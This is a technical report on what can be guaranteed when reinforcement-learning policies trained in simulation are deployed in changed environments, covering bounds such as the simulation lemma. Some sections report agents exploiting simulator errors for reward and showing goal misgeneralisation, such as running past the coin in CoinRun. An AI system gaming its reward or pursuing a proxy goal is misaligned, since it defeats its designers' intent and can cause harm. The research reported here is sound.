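# Zero-shot transfer of reinforcement-learning policies: what can be guaranteed before deployment in a changed environment

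## The problem: training in one environment and acting in another

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports that hard problems typically require billions of interactions, the equivalent of many human lifetimes. Trial and error is also dangerous when the machine can break something. For both reasons, engineers often train the agent in a simulator and then transfer it to the real robot, vehicle or plant.

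A simulator is almost never an exact copy of the environment where the agent is deployed. In zero-shot transfer, the agent must perform in that environment from the first moment, without having trained on any data from it. Many agents trained this way do work, but it is harder to prove anything beforehand about how much reward they will collect or how much damage they might do. What can be proved depends heavily on the assumptions about how the two environments differ.

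### Policies and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each possible next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

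A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big],\qquad s_0=s$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The discount factor is usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 after 100 steps counts as about 3.7. If no single reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. That number is also roughly how many steps ahead matter.

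### A robot with two routes

Take a delivery robot that can reach its destination in two ways. The detour is long and dry, and pays 6. The short route crosses a smooth floor, and pays 10 if the robot stays upright and −100 if it slips. With slip probability $p$, the short route is worth

$$10(1-p)-100p = 10-110p.$$

The whole trip is a single decision, so the discount factor plays no part.

Suppose the simulated floor has $p = 0.01$. The short route is then worth $10 - 110p = 8.9$ per trip and the detour 6, so training correctly picks the short route for the simulator. But the real floor has $p = 0.10$, which lowers the short route's value to −1 and leaves the detour's at 6. The policy still takes the short route because nothing in its training depended on the real floor, and more training in the same simulator would only reinforce that choice. The two routes are equally good at $p \approx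 0.036$, so an error of less than three percentage points in the simulated slip probability is enough to change which route is better.

Two easily confused quantities measure the damage. The sim-to-real gap is the best achievable value in the new environment minus the transferred policy's value there, which is 6 − (−1) = 7. The generalisation gap is the policy's value in the training environment minus its value in the new one, which is 8.9 − (−1) = 9.9. At $p = 0.03$, the short route's value drops from 8.9 to 6.7, so the generalisation gap is 2.2, but the sim-to-real gap is zero because the short route is still the better one.

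### What can change

A policy trains in one or more source environments and acts in a target environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each environment by a "context", a seed or list of parameters that determines all its details. The policy trains on one set of contexts and then acts in another, with no further training and no data from the second set. The survey sorts the possible differences between contexts into four kinds and counts how many of 55 test environments vary each kind.

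| What changes | For the delivery robot | For a self-driving car | Test environments that vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | It sets off from another room | Another city | 42 |
| Observations | Dust covers the camera | Weather and lighting | 29 |
| Reward | A slip now costs 500 | Another destination | 20 |
| Dynamics | The floor is wet | Another road surface | 19 |

Only one of the 55 varies the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues say this is because redrawing a scene or moving its objects takes less engineering effort than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

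The theory focuses on changes in dynamics. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the source and target environments share states, actions and rewards, and differ only in dynamics. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) also allows the starting states to differ. Such guarantees can cover a change in the robot's dynamics caused by a wet floor, but they do not directly cover the effect of a dusty camera on its observations.

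Transfer also depends on whether the target comes from the same distribution as the sources. In Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, a policy usually trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full distribution from which those levels were drawn. A real building, however, is not drawn from a simulator's distribution of buildings. Kirk and colleagues give sim-to-real transfer as a standard case where source and target come from different distributions.

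### "Zero-shot RL" usually means something else

Much of the literature uses "zero-shot reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which the environment stays fixed and the reward changes. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, ask for an agent that first explores an environment without rewards and can then carry out any task there with no more learning or planning. They explicitly exclude sim-to-real transfer and slight changes to the environment. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, formally define the problem as a family of MDPs that differ only in their reward. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the phrase in this sense.

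The delivery robot shows why a method that can adapt to a new reward may still fail in a changed environment. Many of these methods store how often a policy will visit each state, then multiply those numbers by rewards specified later. For the short route, the stored numbers are 0.99 for arriving and 0.01 for falling. With rewards of 10 and −100, the route's value is 8.9. If the owner changes the reward for a fall to −500, the value drops to 4.9 and the robot switches to the detour without retraining. But if the floor gets wet, the stored numbers become wrong, and changing the rewards cannot correct them.

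Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found this failure in forward-backward representations, a leading method of this type. In one experiment, they changed the positions of doors and walls between episodes. A model trained on the mixed layouts averaged the possible futures across them, and the resulting policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those it had trained on. They then added a network that infers the current dynamics, which raised returns up to twofold over the baselines. The network needs a short recorded run from the new environment, so the method uses target data but requires no retraining.

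Jeen uses the phrase for both problems and separates them as task generalisation and dynamics generalisation. A thermostat trained to hold a house at 22°C faces a new task if it must now hold the same house at 18°C, and new dynamics if it must hold an office block at 22°C. In the rest of this report, zero-shot transfer means transfer to new dynamics with the task unchanged.

### Reward and safety are separate promises

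In the robot example a fall is just a large negative reward. The usual alternative is a constrained MDP, which adds a second signal, cost, and a fixed budget for its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected total is essentially the probability of failure. For the robot it is simply $p$ on the short route and 0 on the detour.

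Suppose the owner will accept a slip on at most 2% of trips. At $p = 0.03$ the short route breaks this limit, but it is still the best policy for reward because it is worth 6.7 and the detour is worth 6. A larger penalty for slipping can fix this, but it has to be the right size. To make the best policy switch to the detour at exactly 2%, the penalty has to be 190 instead of 100. If the detour were worth 3 instead of 6, the penalty would have to be 340. Kushwaha and colleagues see this as a weakness of folding safety into the reward, because someone has to tune the weights and a badly chosen weight gives no assurance that the policy respects the limit.

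The constraint applies to an average over trips. At $p = 0.03$, a robot that takes the short route on a random two-thirds of trips slips on 2% of all trips, which meets the budget, and earns about 6.5, more than it would by always taking the detour. The owner has to decide whether that counts as safe. Some applications need a much stricter limit that holds at every step, such as a maximum torque on a robot's joint.

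A policy can satisfy a constraint in the source environment and violate it in the target. The short route stays comfortably within the 2% limit in the simulator but exceeds it fivefold on the real floor. The central problem in *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is how to train a policy only in simulation and still keep its expected cost within budget from its first use in the real world. Training across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, known as domain randomisation, does not solve this problem, because the average cost across the simulators can still be lower than the true cost.

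Measuring reward may not reveal that a policy is unsafe. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports tests of a policy trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated car task. Over 10,000 episodes, the policy never failed the task but failed on safety in 19.5% of them. After a mild change to the layout, it still never failed the task, but safety failures rose to 90.9%. Under another perturbation, task failures rose from none to 58.9%, while safety failures fell to 15.3%. A lower bound on reward therefore cannot replace an upper bound on safety cost. Nor can a bound on safety cost replace one on reward, since a delivery robot that never leaves its dock is safe but makes no deliveries.

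### What a guarantee ranges over

Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove anything about performance in new contexts without further assumptions, because one can always invent a target environment where nothing from the source environments carries over. Every guarantee therefore has to assume some link between source and target. The guarantees in the literature take three broad forms, which differ in the range of environments they cover.

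One form of guarantee covers every environment in an uncertainty set, the collection of environments that the target might be. The designer fixes this set and looks for the policy whose worst value over it is highest. If $p$ is at most 0.03, the short route is worth at least 6.7, which is better than the detour's 6. If $p$ might be as high as 0.05, the short route's worst value is 4.5, so the detour is better. The guarantee requires the target to be in the set, so the figure of 6.7 does not apply to a floor with $p = 0.10$. Zhang and colleagues build their sets from a known upper limit on the distance between each source and the target. Without a known limit, the designer can use the largest possible distance. The guarantee then always holds, but the policy is very cautious.

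Another form of guarantee covers most environments drawn from a distribution. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives an example similar to the two routes: a drone can fly straight to its goal past obstacles in light wind, but needs a detour to be reliable in strong wind. The paper bounds the violation risk instead of requiring the guarantee to hold in the worst wind imaginable. This risk is the probability that a newly drawn environment gives the policy less than its guaranteed performance. If 95% of buildings have floors with $p$ of at most 0.02 and the rest have $p = 0.10$, the short route has a guaranteed value of 7.8 with a violation risk of 5%.

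In practice nobody knows the distribution, and the designer has only a sample of environments to test. That brings in a second probability:

$$\Pr\{\text{violation risk}\le\varepsilon\}\;\ge\;1-\eta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ accounts for the chance that the robot lands in a bad building, and $\eta$ for the chance that the test sample was misleading. A bound like this, which holds with a stated confidence over the samples used to derive it, is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had already derived one by finding a policy robust to every sampled environment and bounding the chance that it fails in a new one. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to sampled environments that are known only through recorded runs. These guarantees do not help a customer whose building is in the bad 5%, because they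 remain true even though the robot there falls on one trip in ten.

That customer needs a guarantee for one given policy in one given environment, at a stated confidence level. The direct way to get it is to run the policy and count failures, as *CORE-RL* does in simulation. For the robot, 81 trips over the real floor without a failure would establish with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.036. But the robot would have to make those trips before anyone knew whether the floor was safe, and at $p = 0.10$ the first failure would come after about ten trips on average.

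Tangri and Calliess avoid the trial runs by assuming that a safe older policy already operates in the target environment. They reweight its recorded runs to estimate the new policy's cost there, and deploy the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on that cost is within the limit. They contrast this certificate, which covers the particular policy to be deployed, with the guarantees of methods such as *SPiDR*, which cover the training procedure and an assumed set of environments. A poor simulator cannot invalidate their certificate, though it can increase the amount of data needed. Training uses no data from the runs used for the test, but the certificate requires data from the target. It also requires the older policy to take the new policy's actions at least some of the time, because a robot that has only used the detour provides no evidence about the smooth floor.

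## Why a trained policy fails when the environment changes

The delivery robot fails because one number in its simulator is wrong. Trained policies also fail for reasons that have little to do with such errors, and in some experiments they fail even though the dynamics do not change. A guarantee about changed dynamics therefore helps with only some of these failures.

### The optimiser exploits errors in the simulator

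Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. A policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator's errors favour it, and the score alone does not show which. The selected policy's score is therefore too high on average, even if the simulator underestimates policies as often as it overestimates them.

Suppose the real slip probability is 0.04, so the short route is worth 5.6 and the detour is worth 6. An engineer measures the floor imperfectly and sets the simulator's slip probability to either 0.01 or 0.07 with equal chance, which is correct on average. At 0.01, training produces a policy that takes the short route, with a simulated value of 8.9. At 0.07, it produces a policy that takes the detour, with a simulated value of 6. The average simulated value is 7.45, but the average real value of the chosen routes is only 5.8.

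Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimisation bias and define it as

$$b=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right]-\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\;\ge\;0$$

$\xi$ is a random draw of physical parameters such as friction, $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the value of the policy with parameters $\theta$ under that physics, and $\hat J_n$ is the average value over $n$ sampled simulators. In the example, $n=1$ and the bias is 7.45 − 6 = 1.45. The bias cannot be negative, because the best policy for a sample of simulators scores at least as well on that sample as the policy that is best overall. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows. But the definition assumes that the real machine's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulators', so adding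 simulators does not help if they all leave out the same physical effect.

Muratore and colleagues tested transfer on two real machines, a tilting plate that must centre a ball and a cart that must keep a pole upright. Policies trained with PPO in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, each policy got 40 attempts with the ball and 10 with the pole. The single-simulator policies failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial, while policies trained on randomised simulators mostly succeeded. A good score in simulation can therefore be a poor guide to performance on hardware, although these trials do not show whether the policies had exploited the simulator or were simply fragile.

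A policy can learn to exploit errors in its simulator. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), a simulated robot arm learned to operate objects such as cabinets. Several cabinet models had faulty sliding joints that rebounded or oscillated after contact, and policies could succeed at the task by using this physically implausible motion.

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) suggests why policies so readily learn to exploit such errors. The paper uses a lightweight simulator of a robotic fish, fitted to moderate swimming motions, that omits effects such as vortex shedding. In this simulator, a policy with direct control of the motor learned to command a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The paper's explanation is that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward", so training pushes the policy towards motions that the simulator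 models badly. To prevent this, the study let the policy choose only a few swimming parameters, which keeps it within the range where the simulated physics is roughly right. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the study never ran a policy with direct motor control on the real fish.

A policy can fail in a new environment even when the simulator it trained in predicts that environment more accurately. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot and serves as a simulator for training policies. Policies trained in the published version could walk when Singh tested them in a separate physics model. He then fine-tuned 18 copies of the network on data from that physics model. All 18 predicted the physics better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced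 policies that failed. Every simulator he trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. The published recording contains no falls for a simulator to learn from. These results cover one robot on flat ground and include no hardware tests.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a simulator should be trained to minimise the largest gap between any policy's simulated and real value, rather than prediction error. It treats training as a game in which an opponent searches for the policy with the largest gap and the simulator is adjusted to reduce it. This directly targets the exploitation of simulator errors, but it needs data from the real environment.

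### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake has no effect on which picture comes next. If a wet floor pushes the delivery robot slightly sideways, its next action starts from a position that may never have come up in training, and that action is more likely to be bad. If each step has a 1% chance of taking the robot out of the familiar states for good, 63% of 100-step runs will leave them.

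Research on imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert, calls this compounding error. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study the extreme case, where the policy learns from demonstrations in one environment and is deployed in another with arbitrarily different dynamics. If the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even infinite data from the first cannot determine the right actions in the second. A policy trained on rewards has the same problem, because training gives it no reason to prefer one action over another in a state unlike any it has reached. Goel and colleagues let the policy stop at the first state where other policies that fit the demonstrations disagree with it. To limit how often it goes wrong before stopping, they need recordings of the states the expert visits in the second environment.

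Singh's experiments show how poorly a short test predicts behaviour over a long run. A learned simulator uses each prediction as its next input, so its errors can carry it away from its training data, as a policy's errors can. Singh compared networks trained to predict one step from true recorded states with networks trained to run forward on their own predictions. He used ten recorded episodes of walking, holding out each one in turn for testing. The one-step networks were more accurate one step ahead, but after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the networks trained on their own predictions were more accurate on all ten episodes. After two seconds, the one-step networks already had 2.6 times the error of the others.

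Removing 30% of a network's weights had a similar delayed effect. The smaller network kept 90% of the original's advantage over a forecast of no change when predicting one step ahead, but only 39% when predicting two seconds ahead. Testing only the next step would have missed most of the loss.

### Too few training environments leave the right behaviour undetermined

Even when the training environments are perfectly accurate, a policy can fail in a new one because there were too few of them to determine what it should do there. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map, which works whenever it interprets the map correctly. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all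 their maps perfectly, so training rewards using the map over looking through the windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal problem. After training on data $D$, several environments $M$ remain possible, with probabilities $P(M\mid D)$. Deployment amounts to drawing one of them and acting in it without knowing which one it is. The expected value of a policy is then

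$$J_{\mathrm{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its value in environment $M$. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The hidden part here is the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call the problem an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from limited knowledge, even if the agent's sensors are perfect.

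An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no memory and no randomness, and standard algorithms search for one. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the optimal policy may need memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about the environment.

Ghosh and colleagues show this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its type, losing one point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. A version that never repeated a wrong guess did better on new pictures, as did one that guessed at random after its first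 mistake. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so the difference could not have been detected from training scores.

Suppose the evidence makes a picture 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat. Always guessing "shirt" costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. A policy with memory guesses "shirt" and then "coat", which costs 0.2. A policy without memory cannot know that it has already tried "shirt", so it has to randomise. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes $1/\pi(y)-1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct, ignoring the time limit. The best probabilities therefore minimise

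$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)}-1\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(y)\propto\sqrt{p(y)}.$$

The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2:1, so the policy should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time, which leads to an average of 0.8 wrong guesses. Guessing "shirt" 80% of the time would lead to an average of 1. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about each picture, so adding a fixed amount to every policy is not a general solution.

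The policy that does best on average may even choose an action that is wrong in every possible environment. Suppose every building has two smooth corridors, one dry and one wet, and the robot cannot tell which is which. The dry corridor gives a reward of 10, the wet one −1 and a detour 6. The dry corridor is always better than the detour, but picking a corridor at random gives only 4.5 on average, so the robot should take the detour. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen. They also prove that a policy which is optimal in almost all environments can do worse on average than random actions, if its losses in the remaining few are large enough.

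Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels in each of four Procgen games, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, which did not happen with LEEP. As they acknowledge, four policies only crudely represent all the environments that the data allow. The theory also assumes that $P(M\mid D)$ gives suitable weight to the true environment, which may not hold if the designer has overlooked a physical effect.

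### The policy memorises irrelevant details

A policy that acts on camera images can use anything in the image that predicts reward during training. With 100 training levels, the background or the shape of one platform may be enough to identify the level, and the policy can memorise a sequence of moves for each one. Such a policy performs well on the training levels but fails on new ones.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the effect in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels where the player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, each for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two types of neural network, averaged over five repetitions.

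| Training levels | Smaller network, training | Smaller network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The larger network needed far fewer training levels to close this gap in success rate. The gap was harder to close in mazes, where the larger network, with added memory, still had a gap of nearly 12 percentage points after training on 16,000 mazes.

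The gap alone does not show what the agents had memorised. Covering random patches of the training images with random colours improved test scores, which suggests that visual details were part of the problem. Random actions during training helped more than any other standard remedy Cobbe and colleagues tried, possibly because they disrupt memorised sequences of moves. Ghosh and colleagues see the success of such methods as support for their argument, since a policy that must cope with randomness learns to act under uncertainty.

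The Procgen suite extended the test to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels per game and found that it took as many as 10,000 to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in older video-game benchmarks. These agents progressed through the first several levels in most games, but their poor scores when the order was randomized showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

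These results are several years old, but researchers still use the protocol. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 500 levels in each of eight Procgen games and tests on the full range of levels. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely entirely on random generation, because a researcher who controls only a random seed cannot change one factor at a time to find the cause of a failure.

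### The policy competently pursues the wrong goal

In the original CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this version and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in the new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. This failure can do more harm than incompetence, because a capable policy can get much further towards a bad outcome.

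Researchers tested whether the agents were heading for the final wall, where the coin had always been during training, or simply moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The same agent's policy and reward estimates had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

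Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Later work found that a little variety in training is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The mice went to the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, while in a third task 1% was enough.

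They also prove that including a few training levels where the two goals differ may not correct the policy. Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the goals differ on a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ in average training reward. If training stops once average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, such a policy can count as fully trained, however badly it does on the levels where the goals differ.

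Their alternative trains against an adversary that picks the levels with the greatest regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value on that level. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where this loses reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best value under any distribution over the same levels, provided it can observe which level it is in. In the cheese maze, all their regret-based methods learned the right goal when exceptions made up only 1% of levels. In the keys-and-chests task, however, one of them did worse than ordinary random training because it estimated regret badly. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels, and it does not cover levels the designer cannot generate.

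It is hard to predict which wrong goal a policy will adopt. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from training. The agents' choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs held back from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so the most recent reward was not enough to predict behaviour.

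Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preference evidently depends on details of the objects and the training, so we can't expect a general rule, such as a preference for colour, to hold for a new agent.

### What a model of changed dynamics covers

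*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) separates mismatches in what a policy observes from mismatches in what its actions do. Changed transition probabilities can represent many mismatches in what actions do. For example, a rebounding drawer, a slippery floor and a motor that cannot follow a rapid command all change how likely each next state is after a given action. If a lower bound on value holds for every policy at once, it also holds for a trained policy that exploits the simulator, but a bound that holds only for a policy fixed in advance does not necessarily do so.

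A guarantee covers unfamiliar states if its assumed limit on the dynamics error also holds in the states the policy will reach. A limit estimated from recordings of normal walking may be far too small for a robot that has started to fall. A guarantee covers uncertainty about the right behaviour if the possible environments differ in their dynamics, as the buildings with wet and dry corridors do, and the designer has included all of them.

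The model mostly does not cover failures caused by memorised details or wrong goals. CoinRun has the same rules in training and testing, so the distance between the two sets of dynamics is zero, yet success can drop from 99% to 67%, or the agent can run straight past the coin. A bound based on dynamics still holds, because it compares the same policy from the same starting state in two environments, and the policy would have done just as badly in the source environment if it had started from a level with the coin in the middle. A designer can therefore catch some of these failures before deployment by testing the policy in the simulator from starting states that training left out. That test will not reveal the effect of dust on the camera unless the simulator can produce dusty images.

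## How far performance can fall, and what must be assumed

The simulation lemma is a theorem that limits how much value any policy can lose when a simulator's dynamics are wrong by a known amount. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 for research on exploration, and many guarantees about changed dynamics build on it. The limit is often too loose to be useful. The designer must also know how wrong the simulator is, and cannot learn this from simulator data alone.

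### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the simulated robot slips with probability 0.01 and the real one with probability 0.10, the distance is 0.09. Suppose the source and target have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, and their transitions differ by at most $e$ for every action in every state.

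Let $\hat P$ and $\hat V$ be the transition probabilities and the policy's value in the source, and $P$ and $V$ the same quantities in the target. In either environment, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Subtracting the same equation for $\hat V$ cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting $\sum P\hat V$ then splits the difference into two parts:

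$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)\Big]$$

The part with $P-\hat P$ is the effect of one wrong step. The error moves at most $e$ of the probability, between states whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The other part is the difference in value at the next state, which cannot exceed $\Delta$, the largest difference at any state. Therefore

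$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much a single wrong step can cost, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong.

At $\gamma=0.95$ the largest possible value is 20, and the bound is $380e$. If $e=0.01$, the loss is at most 3.8, so a policy worth 15 in the simulator is worth at least 11.2 in the target. The bound holds for every policy at once, even one that exploits the simulator. But once $e$ exceeds about 0.053, the bound is more than 20 and therefore useless. At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is about 0.01.

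The proof is wasteful because it charges the full error at every step, even after the two environments have diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two still share. At least a fraction $1-e$ of it survives each step. At $e=0.01$, the original argument uses up all the probability in 100 steps, when at least 37% is in fact still shared. Their bound is

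$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

The bound cannot be improved without more information. For example, a robot earns a reward of 1 per step while upright. In the simulator it never falls, but in the target it falls with probability $e$ at each step and then earns nothing more. The difference between its expected total reward in the simulator and in the target is exactly the bound.

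| Error $e$ | Largest loss at $\gamma=0.95$, original lemma | Largest loss, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.053 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | No useful limit | 13.1 |
| 1 | No useful limit | 19 |

These figures limit the generalisation gap, which compares one policy in two environments. The limit on the sim-to-real gap is twice as large, because value estimates from the simulator can be too low for the target's best policy and too high for the policy chosen in training. At $e=0.01$ this larger limit is 7.6 by the original lemma and 6.4 by Lobel and Parr's.

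A designer can often get a tighter bound by using the values of states in the simulator. The lemma allows for a wrong step that loses the full 20, but in a task where the robot can recover from mistakes, the best and worst states may differ by only 5. The limit on the sim-to-real gap then falls from 7.6 to 1.9. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, prove bounds of this kind using either the source's or the target's optimal value function. They consider the source version more useful in practice, since finding the optimal policy for the simulator also produces its value function. The target version depends on an unknown function and has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

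### When small displacements matter little

Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart states are. A simulator that always misplaces the robot by a millimetre gets the maximum distance of 1, the same as one that puts it in another building. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of an environment that randomly adds or subtracts $c_1$ from the state and a simulator that uses $c_2$ instead. If the possible next states do not overlap, the total variation distance is 1 however close $c_1$ and $c_2$ are.

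The Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, is only $|c_1-c_2|$. To use it, the designer needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the value can change per unit of distance between states. If the Wasserstein distance is at most $w$ for every action in every state, one wrong step changes the expected next value by at most $Lw$. Putting this in place of $e/(1-\gamma)$ in the proof gives

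$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma L w}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the simulator is always wrong by 2 cm and the simulated value changes by at most 5 per metre, the bound is 0.95 × 5 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 1.9, while total variation gives no useful limit. Bozkurt and colleagues apply the same idea to a simulator that leaves out random noise. Its Wasserstein distance from reality is at most the average size of the noise, so leaving out small noise reduces performance only slightly if the value function is smooth.

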